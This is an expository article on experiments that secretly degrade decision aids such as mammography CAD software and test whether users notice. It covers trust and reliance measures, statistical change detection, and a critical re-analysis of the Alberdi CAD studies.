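# Experiments with covertly degraded decision aids and whether users notice

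## What a covertly degraded aid is and what counts as noticing

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a cue, classification, forecast or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Examples include software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays and chess engines that suggest moves. In some experiments, researchers secretly make the aid worse and watch whether users notice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, for example, general practitioners diagnosed ten skin lesions from images, then saw an AI system's diagnosis of each and could change their answers. The researchers presented the exercise as a simulation to assess how far doctors agreed with the AI. They told the doctors only afterwards, by email, that some of the AI's diagnoses had been wrong.

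Covert degradation is any reduction in an aid's accuracy that its users are not told about when it happens. The experiments are relevant to a common safety arrangement in which a person makes the final decision so that someone can catch the machine's mistakes.

### How an aid can be wrong

Reliability is the share of cases on which the aid is correct. It does not distinguish between types of error. An aid that detects targets, such as tumours or hostile ships, can commit a miss by failing to flag a real target, or a false alarm by flagging something that is not one. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the aid flags, and specificity is the share of non-targets that it leaves unflagged. If ten of 1,000 scans show a cancer, an aid that never flags anything is correct on the other 990. Its reliability is 99% and its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is zero.

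Researchers degrade aids mainly by planting errors among otherwise normal outputs or by picking cases that the aid happens to get wrong. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used planted errors. Participants learned to classify simulated tissue samples by their dark and light cells, then judged 60 samples with a fictitious AI's verdict above each. The AI was right on 50. Half of the 60 samples were mostly dark and half mostly light, but all ten errors fell on the samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells. If "mostly light" means a healthy sample, the AI had perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 20 out of 30, and all its errors were false alarms. If "mostly light" means a diseased sample, the same ten errors are misses, although reliability is still 83%.

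The other method is a reliability shift, a change in the aid's accuracy partway through a session. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, when the ratio was 51 to 49. For one group, the aid's accuracy fell by ten percentage points every 50 images, from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Other researchers lower the accuracy all at once.

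The methods overlap, since a cluster of planted errors late in a session amounts to a shift. A hidden change can also affect only one kind of error. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, for example, marks areas of a medical image that may be abnormal. In a British study, mammogram readers used CAD output that missed two thirds of the cancers.

### Why researchers hide the change

Users who are told that an aid has got worse will treat it differently, and the experimenter then measures the effect of the announcement. *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes* (Barrett, Neuberg and Luce, 2023) gives this as a primary reason for deception in psychology generally, since people change their behaviour once they know what is being studied. Some researchers test disclosure itself. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, one condition let participants learn the AI's accuracy,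 which could be as low as 20%, before their final guesses, so that they might adjust their reliance on it. Disclosure can also raise trust, as in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, where people who knew a target recognition system's false-alarm rate trusted it more than people who did not.

*Bending Our Ethics Code*, a review of deception in psychological research, defines deception as giving false information and does not count withholding the range of experimental manipulations. Under this definition, researchers who lowered an aid's accuracy without announcing it would be deceiving participants only if they also gave false information, such as a promise that the aid would stay accurate. The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022), the national policy on research ethics, is broader and counts partial disclosure as an alteration to normal consent. An ethics board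 may approve such an alteration only if, among other conditions, the risk to participants is minimal and the researchers could not properly answer their question with full consent beforehand.

Researchers who deceive participants are also expected to debrief them afterwards. They explain what they hid and why they had to hide it, respond to any concerns and, where possible, let people withdraw their data. They should debrief participants before merging or anonymizing the records, while they can still find one person's answers. Debriefing also had a practical benefit for the doctors in the skin-lesion study, who might otherwise have remembered a wrong diagnosis as a right one.

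### Four signs of noticing

The clearest sign of noticing is an explicit report, in which the user says or writes that the aid has got worse, or presses a button to indicate it. A report made during the session also lets researchers measure the detection delay, the number of cases between the shift and the user's first sign of noticing it. But some people complain even when the aid has not changed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues that something is wrong. On that view, a report is weak evidence of noticing unless researchers also know how often people say the aid has got worse when it has not.

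Silence is also hard to interpret. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes secretly manipulating people's own responses, then asking those who had noticed but kept quiet for their reasons. The options included having pressed the wrong key, a computer fault, a belief that it was part of the experiment, and not caring. Any of these could keep the user of a failing aid quiet. Questioning participants at the end doesn't settle the matter either. *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that nobody has systematically validated the questions psychologists use to find out whether participants suspected something. In it, the psychologist David Chester points out that asking may itself change the answers, because people then look back on the study with suspicion.

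Asking users to estimate the aid's accuracy avoids some of these problems. The researcher asks, perhaps after every case, how likely the aid is to be right next time, and can compare the answers with its true accuracy. But an estimate may fall gradually over fifty cases without any moment at which the person could be said to have noticed.

A trust rating, which records how far users say they can depend on the aid, is a vaguer sign of noticing. Holland and colleagues had participants use a slider every ten images to mark how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system."

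Reliance is how far users' decisions actually follow the aid. Holland and colleagues, who call it dependence, had participants answer before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. When the first answer differed from the aid's, they counted how often the participant switched. Simple agreement is a poorer measure because users can agree with the aid without relying on it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants were 65% accurate on their own and the AI was 75% accurate. If the choice were two-way and errors were independent, a person with 65% accuracy who never looked at the AI would still agree with it 57.5% of the time.

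### Why the signs can disagree

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, distinguishes trust, an attitude that scales can measure, from reliance, a behaviour that researchers have to observe. The two often occur together but need not. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a person may think little of a system and have to rely on it anyway, or think highly of it merely because it tends to agree with them.

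Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, found a gap of this sort in an online game with 435 participants. Players drilled for oil by clicking on cells of a 32-by-32 map, with 25 clicks on each of three maps. Each click revealed the cell's yield. An aid suggested where to drill, and the researchers made it less accurate by adding random noise that moved its suggestions away from the original cells. They tuned the noise so that the aid's quality would not be immediately obvious. On its own, the aid would have scored a median of 74 points per click in its high-accuracy version, 48 in the medium and 33 in the low.

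Players clicked closer to the suggestions when the aid was more accurate. With the low-accuracy version, after the opening move, their clicks were about as far from the suggestion as two random points on the map are from each other, roughly 16.6 cells, so they had more or less stopped using it. Yet in an eight-item exit survey scored out of 40, median acceptance differed by less than 5 points between the versions, and most players scored between 20 and 30. High acceptance was more common with the better versions, but survey responses differed much less between versions than clicks did. Solans and colleagues infer that users might fail to detect a malfunctioning aid.

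The data don't support an inference that strong. The survey included items on the aid's speed and on whether people liked using it, so a fast, pleasant and useless aid would still earn a fair number of points. The paper is also inconsistent about its design. The abstract describes accuracy as varying between participants, but the methods section describes different orderings of the three accuracy levels, apparently one level per map. If each player did meet all three, one survey at the end could hardly measure opinions of each level separately, and that alone would make the scores bunch in the middle.

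The clicks may not show that players noticed either. A player who has found a rich patch of the map tends to keep drilling there. An accurate aid will often suggest cells in the same patch and a noisy one will suggest cells elsewhere, so the distance between click and suggestion could grow with the noise even if the player never formed an opinion of the aid. The data show a gap between stated acceptance and behaviour, but it is much less certain how much the players knew about the aid's accuracy.

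### One wrong output or a worse aid

Noticing that one output is wrong is different from noticing that the aid as a whole has got worse. To catch a wrong output, a user needs something in the case itself that contradicts it, such as a count of the cells or a lesion that plainly does not fit the diagnosis. Recognising a decline takes some memory of how often the aid used to be right, and enough recent cases to tell a decline from bad luck, which one or two errors cannot do.

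People can notice individual errors without noticing that the aid has become unreliable, and vice versa. A radiologist who dismisses six plainly wrong prompts in an afternoon, judging each on its own merits, has caught six errors but may still think the software is fine. A participant judging a 51-to-49 split of blue and orange can seldom tell that a particular recommendation is wrong, but if someone shows him the right answers, he may well work out that the aid now fails half the time.

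The difference affects the quality of decisions. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The radiologist does this without suspecting any trend. A user who knows only that the aid has got worse can only discount all of its advice. If the aid's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70% and the user alone is right 60% of the time, abandoning the aid makes the decisions worse.

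Misses are especially hard to notice because they leave the spot that needs attention unmarked, whereas a false alarm gives the user a mark to inspect and reject. Through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of doing one's own checking even when the cue is wrong, the user takes the absence of a mark as an all-clear and overlooks the error.

Accuracy estimates and trust ratings concern the aid as a whole, but a fall in reliance could come from either kind of noticing. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time unaided on a two-way choice, with errors independent of the aid's. When the two disagree, the user is right in about a fifth of cases if the aid is 90% accurate, and in 70% of cases if it is 50% accurate. A user who simply rechecks every disputed case will therefore tend to switch to the aid's answer less often as the aid gets worse, and measured reliance will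 fall even though the user has drawn no conclusion about the aid.

### Outcome feedback and forewarning

Outcome feedback, which tells users the right answer after each case, is one of the two conditions that vary most between experiments. The oil drillers got it on every click. The participants who judged colours for Holland and colleagues did not, but Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, later ran a similar colour task that showed the true answer after every trial. Users who get feedback can find out that the aid has got worse by counting its errors, while those who don't can only compare it with their own judgement, which may be less accurate than the aid. Solans and colleagues caution that professionals rarely get immediate feedback; in criminal justice, the consequences of a decision may take years to appear.

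Forewarning means telling users beforehand that the aid may err or get worse, and it can be more or less specific. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) told participants that the aid was imperfect, but not its exact reliability. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* gave a stronger hint, telling participants with a 65% reliable aid that errors might be relatively common and those with a 90% reliable aid that errors might happen occasionally.

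Warning users that an aid sometimes makes mistakes differs from warning them that it may deteriorate partway through. Users who expect occasional mistakes can easily explain each new one, so they have less reason to suspect a decline. If they expect a decline, they will look for it and may report one that never happened.

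## How many cases it takes to detect a drop in accuracy

Whether a user was slow to notice a decline depends on how soon anyone could have noticed it. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes two or more errors in about a quarter of all runs of ten cases, while one that has fallen to 80% makes one error or none in more than a third of them. So after ten cases, even someone who knows every right answer can't reliably tell the two aids apart. Researchers can use statistical theory to calculate how many cases an ideal observer, with perfect memory and attention, would need to distinguish a real drop from chance, and then judge users against that number.

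### Weighing each output

Suppose the ideal observer sees the right answer after every case and wants to know whether an aid is still right 80% of the time or has dropped to 20%. The degraded aid errs on 80% of cases and the original on 20%, so an error is four times as likely if accuracy has dropped, and a correct output is four times as likely if it hasn't. These likelihood ratios multiply when cases are independent, so three errors in a row are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as likely from the degraded aid.

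Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each output then has a score, its log-likelihood ratio. Here an error scores ln 4, or +1.39, and a correct output scores −1.39. The scores are usually less symmetrical. If the suspected drop is from 90% to 70%, an error scores +1.10, because it is three times as likely after the drop (30% against 10%). A correct output scores only −0.25, because it is nearly as likely after the drop as before (70% against 90%), so it takes more than four correct outputs to offset one error.

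The scores average below zero while the aid is unchanged and above zero once it has got worse. A running total therefore tends to drift down before the change and up afterwards (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald used such totals to choose between two fixed hypotheses. His test stops as soon as the total leaves the range between a lower and an upper limit (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). It suits an aid that has been either good or bad from the start. The test is not enough for an aid that gets worse partway through, because the observer doesn't know when to start the total.

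### A running sum that resets at zero

A plain total gives too much weight to the aid's earlier good results. A hundred outputs at 90% accuracy bring the total to about −12, and if accuracy then falls to 70%, the observer needs about 76 more cases just for the total to return to zero. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, make the same criticism of a popular chart of surgeons' death rates, on which a run of good results can hide a later deterioration.

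E. S. Page's CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), published in 1954, solves the problem with one extra rule. The observer adds each new score to the sum as before, but sets the sum back to zero whenever it would go negative:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score)

The observer reports a decline when the sum reaches a chosen limit, here ln 20, or about 3.0. At that limit, the outputs from some starting point onward are 20 times as likely if the aid got worse at that point as if it never did. For a suspected drop from 90% to 70%, suppose the outputs are error, correct, correct, error, error, correct, error. The sum goes 1.10, 0.85, 0.60, 1.69, 2.79, 2.54, 3.64, so the observer reports a decline at the seventh case.

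A lower limit would bring faster reports but more false ones. This trade-off can be calculated exactly for the drop from 80% to 20%, because the sum then moves up and down in equal steps, and three steps up take it past 3.0. An observer who waits until the sum is three steps up reports the drop after 4.5 cases on average and, if the aid never changes, makes a false report about once every 135 cases. An observer who waits for only two steps up reports the drop after 2.8 cases on average but makes a false report once every 30. Xie and colleagues note that a slight variant of Page's rule is exactly optimal, meaning that no rule with as few false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case.

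Evidence of 20 to 1 does not mean that one report in 20 is false. When Steiner and Woodall simulated surgeons whose patients died at the expected rate of 5%, a limit of 2.9 produced a false signal only about once in 1,300 patients.

### From evidence per case to a number of cases

Call the old accuracy p and the new accuracy q. After the drop, a share q of outputs are correct and score ln(q/p), and the remaining 1 − q are errors and score ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). The average score per case is therefore

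D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If each case adds D to the sum on average, and the observer wants a total of ln 20, then

expected cases ≈ ln(20) / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies the same reasoning to how soon a monitor could detect that a language model has started making things up. Each case supplies D units of evidence on average, so the number of cases needed is the evidence required divided by D. For a drop in accuracy from 90% to 70%, D is 0.7 × (−0.251) + 0.3 × 1.099, or 0.154. If the evidence required is 3.0, detection takes about 20 cases.

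| Old accuracy | New accuracy | Evidence per case (D) | Expected cases with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.832 | 4 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.511 | 6 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.154 | 20 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.044 | 67 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.012 | 245 |

Halving a drop in accuracy from 20 points to 10, or from 10 to 5, multiplies the number of cases needed to detect it by about three and a half. A smaller drop produces fewer errors, and each error is also weaker evidence of a drop, because a 10-point drop only doubles the error rate and a 5-point drop raises it by half.

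The number of cases needed also depends on the aid's initial accuracy. A ten-point drop takes about 18 cases to detect if the aid began at 99%, 67 if it began at 90% and 147 if it began at 60%. A few errors are stronger evidence of a drop if the aid was nearly perfect than if it was already making many. If the observer knows that the aid was never wrong before, the first error is enough to show that its accuracy has dropped.

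If researchers lower an aid's accuracy from 90% to 80% and stop the session 30 cases later, participants who report nothing have missed a drop that even an ideal observer would usually miss. Someone who reports the drop after five cases may have been lucky, or may tend to report declines easily.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the observer knows the accuracy both before and after the drop. A real user has to learn the accuracy before the drop from experience, which is slow. An aid that has been right on 45 of its first 50 cases could plausibly have a true accuracy of about 79% to 96%, so a user with that much experience may be unable to tell whether its accuracy has fallen to 80% or was about 80% all along.

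Users also don't know how large a drop to look for. Steiner and Woodall simulated a death rate that rose from 10% to 12.5% after the first 100 patients. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death was over its limit at patient 200 in 12% of runs. One designed for the actual rise would have signalled in 15%. Knowing the size of the change helped only a little because the change was so small. By the formula, the wait would be more than 900 patients.

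The formula also ignores overshoot, the amount by which the last score carries the sum past the limit. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows that the expected wait is the limit plus the average overshoot, all divided by the average score. The drop from 80% to 20% therefore takes 4.5 cases rather than the 3.6 the formula gives. Resetting the sum at zero shortens the wait, because a run of correct outputs after the change can't pull the sum below zero. For small drops this can cut the average wait by up to about a third, so the larger entries in the table are overestimates. A few chance errors just before the change also shorten the wait by raising the sum early, and Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that the expected delay is longest if the sum is at zero when the change occurs.

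None of these corrections changes the order of the rows or reduces the number of cases needed from hundreds to ten. People often decide on little evidence. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), participants made a judgement after a median of five to seven observations, although by the formula, detecting a fall from 75% to 50% takes about 21.

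The one way a user can fairly detect a drop in fewer cases than the ideal observer is by looking at the kind of errors the aid makes, since the observer here only counts right and wrong outputs. If an aid that used to confuse similar moles suddenly labels a freckle as a burn, that output may be a hundred times as likely from a broken aid as from a working one, which would be enough on its own to pass the 20-to-1 limit.

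### When the user sees only agreement

Without outcome feedback, the user has only agreements and disagreements to count. On a yes/no task, the user and the aid agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the user is right with probability h and the aid with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) use this formula in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* to show that people who judge advisers only by how often they agree with them will underrate good ones, because some disagreements come from the judge's own mistakes. Participants decided which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots, and the experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that each person was right about 71% of the time.

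If a user is right 70% of the time and the aid is right 90% of the time, they agree on 66% of cases (63% where both are right and 3% where both are wrong). When the aid's accuracy falls to 80%, they agree on 62% (56% plus 6%), so a ten-point fall in accuracy lowers agreement by only four points. With 66% and 62% in place of p and q, the formula gives about 855 cases, compared with 67 when the user saw the answers. The fall from 90% to 70% takes about 217 cases to detect instead of 20, and the fall from 80% to 20% takes about 25 instead of 4.

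Users who are less accurate on their own need the aid more, but without feedback they also need more cases to detect a drop in its accuracy. A user who is always right needs no feedback, because every disagreement is an error by the aid. A user who is right 90% of the time needs about 150 cases to detect a fall in the aid's accuracy from 90% to 80%. A user who is guessing agrees with the aid half the time however accurate it is, and so will never detect the drop.

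Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their own confidence as well as agreement, giving more weight to a disagreement when they felt sure of their answer. Suppose the 70% user is 90% accurate on half the cases and guessing on the other half, and can tell which is which. By ignoring the guesses and tracking agreement on the rest, this user can detect the aid's fall from 90% to 80% accuracy in about 305 cases instead of 855. That is still more than four times as many cases as a user with feedback needs.

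Feedback can matter even when an adviser is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), when people learned the right answers, helpful AI assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21%. When people did not learn the answers, helpful assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and consistently wrong ones 48%.

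### Errors that the user and the aid share

The agreement formula assumes that the aid is no more likely to err on cases the user gets wrong than on other cases. This will often be false, because a blurred image or an unusual lesion is hard for both the user and the aid, and an aid trained on people's past judgements may repeat their mistakes. Pescetelli and Yeung note that judging by agreement then leads people to overrate advisers who share their errors.

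Agreement between the user and the aid can be a misleading measure of the aid's accuracy. Suppose the user is right on 70 of 100 cases and wrong on 30. The aid makes ten errors, seven on cases the user gets right and three on cases the user gets wrong, so the two agree on 63 + 3 = 66 cases. Then the aid starts making ten more errors. If five of these fall on cases the user gets right and five on cases the user gets wrong, agreement is still 58 + 8 = 66. The aid's error rate has doubled, but counting agreements won't reveal the change, however many cases the user sees. If all ten new errors fall on cases the user gets wrong, agreement rises to 63 + 13 = 76, and the aid seems to have improved.

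New errors on cases that the user finds easy have the opposite effect. If all ten are on cases the user gets right, agreement falls from 66% to 56%, and detecting the drop in accuracy takes about 140 cases instead of 855. The placement of the errors can therefore matter as much as their number.

### Rare targets

Most screening cases contain nothing to find, and a drop in sensitivity shows only in those that do. Suppose an aid for reading mammograms goes from flagging 90% of cancers to flagging 60%. With those figures as p and q, D is 0.311, and the ideal observer needs about ten cancers to detect the change. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports that screening found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened. At that rate, it takes about 1,100 examinations to accumulate ten known cancers. Detecting a smaller drop, from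 90% to 80%, takes 67 cancers, or about 7,500 examinations.

An observer who tracked only the aid's overall reliability would need far more examinations. If the aid also correctly clears 90% of healthy women's scans, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% lowers its overall reliability from 90% to about 89.7%, and detecting that drop would take more than 70,000 examinations. A change in false alarms is much easier to detect because nearly every scan could produce one. Detecting a fall in specificity from 90% to 80% takes only 67 scans of healthy women.

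Even the figure of 1,100 examinations holds only if the reader soon learns about every cancer, including those the aid missed. A cancer that both the aid and the reader miss is not counted at the time. A reader who relies on the aid will overlook more of the cancers it misses, so the known cancers will make the aid look more sensitive than it is. Some of the missed cancers are found later. According to an NHS leaflet, *Breast screening information for women diagnosed with breast cancer between screening appointments*, about 3 in every 1,000 women with a normal result develop breast cancer before their next appointment three years later. Most of these cancers are new. Some were present at screening but did not show on the mammogram, and in a small number of cases the people checking the mammogram may have missed them.

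## Mammogram readers given an aid that missed two thirds of cancers

In the early 2000s, researchers at City University in London gave 20 mammogram readers a set of cases on which a familiar computer-aided detection (CAD) tool missed two thirds of the cancers. The tool had missed a quarter to a third of the cancers in the sets these readers had seen before. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes how the researchers disguised the difference, how many cancers the readers found, and what the readers said about the tool afterwards.

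### The trial in which readers learned the aid's habits

All 20 readers had taken part in a larger British trial of the tool, the R2 ImageChecker. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports that in this trial 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians read 180 cases between January 2001 and July 2002. Sixty of the cases were cancers. Routine screening had found 40 of them and missed the other 20, which a panel of radiologists who reviewed the films judged it should have caught.

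Each reader went through every case twice, once with the aid and once without, at least a week apart. With the aid, they also had a paper copy of the films showing its prompts, which they were meant to check only after examining the films as usual. After each reading, they decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. On average, readers recalled about 75% of the cancers without the aid and 76% with it, which was not a significant difference.

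Readers had plenty of chances to learn how the aid behaved. It correctly marked 45 of the 60 cancers but also put false prompts on about four fifths of the normal cases. In training, the researchers told readers how often to expect prompts and showed them cases on which the aid tends to place inappropriate ones. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) also describes about a month of observing readers at work. Readers built up a "biography" of the aid, a set of beliefs about what it would and would not mark, and often said they had expected a particular prompt. They complained about false prompts and noticed that the aid sometimes missed obvious features. Some treated a missing prompt as a reason not to recall a woman, although the aid's makers meant it only to draw attention to areas a reader might overlook.

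### How the researchers hid the change

Alberdi and colleagues wanted to estimate how often readers miss a cancer that the aid has also missed, but the trial contained too few such cancers. They ran a follow-up, Study 1, with 60 new cases from the manufacturer's files, chosen so that the aid failed on many of the cancers. The image-processing software was the same version as in the trial, so the tool really made every error. The aid was already worse when the session began, and each reader saw the cases in a different random order, so there was no shift partway through whose detection could be timed.

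The researchers wanted the new set to look like another part of the trial, because readers who realised that the aid was missing more cancers might have compensated. They kept the set at 60 cases and included only five more cancers than the largest earlier set. They also kept the number of cancers the aid marked correctly almost the same, adding only ones it missed, so that readers would see it get cancers right about as often as before.

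| Cases per set of 60 | Trial sets | Study 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 11–13 | 10 |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 2–5 | 11 |
| Cancers with no marks | 1–2 | 9 |
| Normal cases with false marks | 29–34 | 12 |
| Normal cases with no marks | 6–11 | 18 |

Alberdi and colleagues give the share of cancers with incorrect output as 50% in their abstract and 66% in their text. The case counts support the higher figure, since the aid marked only the wrong place on 11 of the 30 cancers and marked nothing on nine, a total of 20.

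The counts also suggest that the change in the aid was less well hidden than the researchers intended. They meant to hold specificity steady and reported it as 27%, within the range they gave for the earlier sets. But the aid left 18 of the 30 normal cases unmarked, which is a specificity of 60%, compared with about 20% in the trial. (The percentages in the text don't match the trial's case counts either.) If the counts are right, the share of normal cases with false alarms fell by about half, while the share of cancers missed more than doubled. The aid's overall accuracy rose from about 37% of cases to 47%, so a reader who tracked only how often it was right would have correctly concluded that it had improved.

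### What the readers could have known

The researchers describe no outcome feedback, either in the trial or in Study 1. An ideal observer who learned the truth about every case would have needed about eight cancers to detect a fall in sensitivity from 75% to 33%. If the aid's earlier sensitivity was 70%, which is closer to the figures Alberdi and colleagues give for the separate trial sets, the observer would have needed about 11. Half the cases in Study 1 were cancers, so this observer would typically have detected the change within the first 16 to 22 cases, well before the end of the session.

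Even without feedback, readers could have checked the aid against their own decisions. In the trial, the aid had correctly marked 86% of the cancers that readers recalled when using it. In Study 1, the average reader recalled about 16 of the 30 cancers, and the aid had correctly marked only about eight of those. To readers, the aid's sensitivity would have appeared to fall from 86% to 51%. An ideal observer could detect a drop of that size from about nine recalled cancers, so the average reader had just enough evidence to notice it.

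The number of films without any marks was a much more obvious clue. It rose from between seven and 13 per set to 27. Readers could see this increase without knowing any diagnoses, but not that nine of the 27 women had cancer.

### What the readers said

In a final questionnaire, the researchers asked readers how the new cases and the aid's behaviour on them differed from those in the trial. Only ten of the 20 readers completed it. Four of the ten answered that the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five said its prompts were more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

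These five apparently noticed a change and took it for an improvement. Alberdi and colleagues treat their answer as a sign of unawareness, because the aid was prompting a smaller share of the cancers. But if the case counts are right, the readers were correct that there were fewer distracting prompts. If they made a mistake, it was judging the aid by its false alarms rather than its misses.

Eight of the ten readers thought the proportion of cancers in the new set was the same as in the earlier sets or lower, although it was higher. With the aid, readers in the trial had recalled about 22 women per set, 15 with cancer and seven without. In Study 1 they recalled about 18, of whom 16 had cancer, so anyone who estimated the number of cancers from their own recalls would have thought there were fewer. Eight readers also found the new cases as easy as the old ones or easier, although they were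 almost certainly harder.

The questionnaire shows that at least four of the 20 readers did not recognise how much worse the aid had become at finding cancers, but not how many did. The paper does not give the other six respondents' answers about missed cancers, and the ten readers who did not reply may have been more or less observant than those who did. The researchers also didn't ask the same questions of readers whose aid had stayed the same, so a reader who said that the aid was missing more cancers might have said so even if it had not changed.

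### How many cancers they found

On average, readers in Study 1 recalled 52% of the cancers, and individual readers ranged from 27% to 70%. The researchers had not expected the figure to be so low. They could not tell whether the aid had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they ran Study 2, in which 19 other readers read the same films without the aid and recalled 68% of the cancers.

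Alberdi and colleagues then showed the cancers to six of the most experienced Study 2 readers, told them where each one was, and asked how hard it was to detect. The researchers concluded from the answers that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, and they repeated the analysis without those six.

| Cancers | With aid, all 30 | Without aid, all 30 | With aid, 24 visible | Without aid, 24 visible |
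|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 81% | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | 55% | 67% |
| Not marked | 21% | 46% | 33% | 54% |
| All | 52% | 68% | 61% | 73% |

The gap was widest for cancers on which the aid had put no marks at all. Readers with the aid recalled fewer than half as many of these as readers without it. The differences for unmarked and wrongly marked cancers were statistically significant with or without the six doubtful cases, but the difference for correctly marked cancers was not.

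Readers with the aid also recalled fewer of the healthy women whose films had no marks, 6% compared with 12% without it. So on unmarked films they made roughly half as many recalls whether or not there was a cancer. This looks more like a general reluctance to recall anyone whose film the aid had not marked than a specific failure to see tumours. The reluctance spared some healthy women further tests, but a third of the women with unmarked films in this set had cancer.

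### How much of the difference came from the aid

Harder cases explain part of the low sensitivity. Readers with the aid had recalled 76% of the cancers in the trial, but they recalled 52% of those in the new set. Readers without the aid recalled 68% of the cancers in the new set, so perhaps eight points of the fall come from harder films. The other 16 points are the difference between Study 1 and Study 2, and the aid may not be responsible for all of that.

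The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two studies at random because they thought of Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. Twelve of the 20 readers with the aid were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. This imbalance probably doesn't explain the result, since Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity between the professional groups. But the readers may have differed in other ways. All 20 readers in Study 1 and 11 of those in Study 2 had been in the trial, so the researchers could have compared the two groups' sensitivity there, but they don't report doing so.

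If the aid's misses fully explained the difference, readers with the aid should have done at least as well as the others on cancers that it marked correctly, but they did nine points worse. That gap could easily be chance. If it reflects a general difference between the two groups, the aid's misses account for roughly 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers and only four of the 13 lost on wrongly marked ones. The evidence that the aid did harm is therefore reasonably good for films without marks and weak for films with marks in the wrong place.

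The trial allows a cleaner comparison because the same people read the same films with and without the aid, and it shows a much smaller effect. Among cancers that the aid missed, readers failed to recall 59% with the aid and 57% without it, a difference well within chance. Alberdi and colleagues also did an analysis limited to cancers on which a reader's two decisions differed. When the aid had missed the cancer, readers did worse with the aid 89 times and better 73 times. When it had marked the cancer correctly, they did worse 113 times and better 147 times. The difference between these two results is statistically significant (p = 0.027), though the test treats hundreds of decisions by the same 50 people on the same 60 cancers as if they were independent.

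The effect may have been smaller partly because few cancers in the trial had no marks at all, and Study 1 found the most harm for unmarked cancers. In a later study reported by Patient Care, doctors found 37.4% of unmarked cancers without CAD and 30.1% with it, a loss between those in the trial and Study 1.

### Effects on individual lesions

A reader can recall a woman with cancer for the wrong reason, by missing the tumour and suspecting a harmless shadow elsewhere. To identify such recalls, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) used the trial's paper forms, on which readers had marked each suspicious area and rated it from 1 to 5. The analysis focused on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. About 13.5% of the recalls in these cases were for something other than the cancer, both with the aid and without it.

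The 45 cases contained 82 cancerous areas. When the aid correctly prompted one of these areas, readers were two percentage points more likely to rate it as suspicious than when they read without the aid. They were nearly four points less likely to rate an area as suspicious if the aid had failed to prompt it, and nearly five points less likely to mark it at all. False prompts had a larger effect, making readers 12 points more likely to mark a harmless area and five points more likely to rate it as suspicious.

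These findings rule out the simplest explanation of the trial's null result, that readers ignored the aid. Its prompts improved some judgements and worsened others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. That balance depends on the mix of cases. In the trial the aid correctly marked three cancers for every one it missed, whereas in Study 1 it missed two for every one it marked.

### Why a missing mark matters

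Alberdi and colleagues consider several ways a missing prompt could cause a reader to miss a cancer. Readers may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, which is the usual account of automation bias. Or they may notice an ambiguous area themselves but decide it is probably harmless because the aid has not marked it. The researchers had watched readers reason in this second way, but they reported in 2005 that they had found no evidence of less thorough searching in either the trial or the follow-up studies. The lesion results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a reader who leaves an area off the form may never have seen it or may have seen it and been reassured by the missing prompt.

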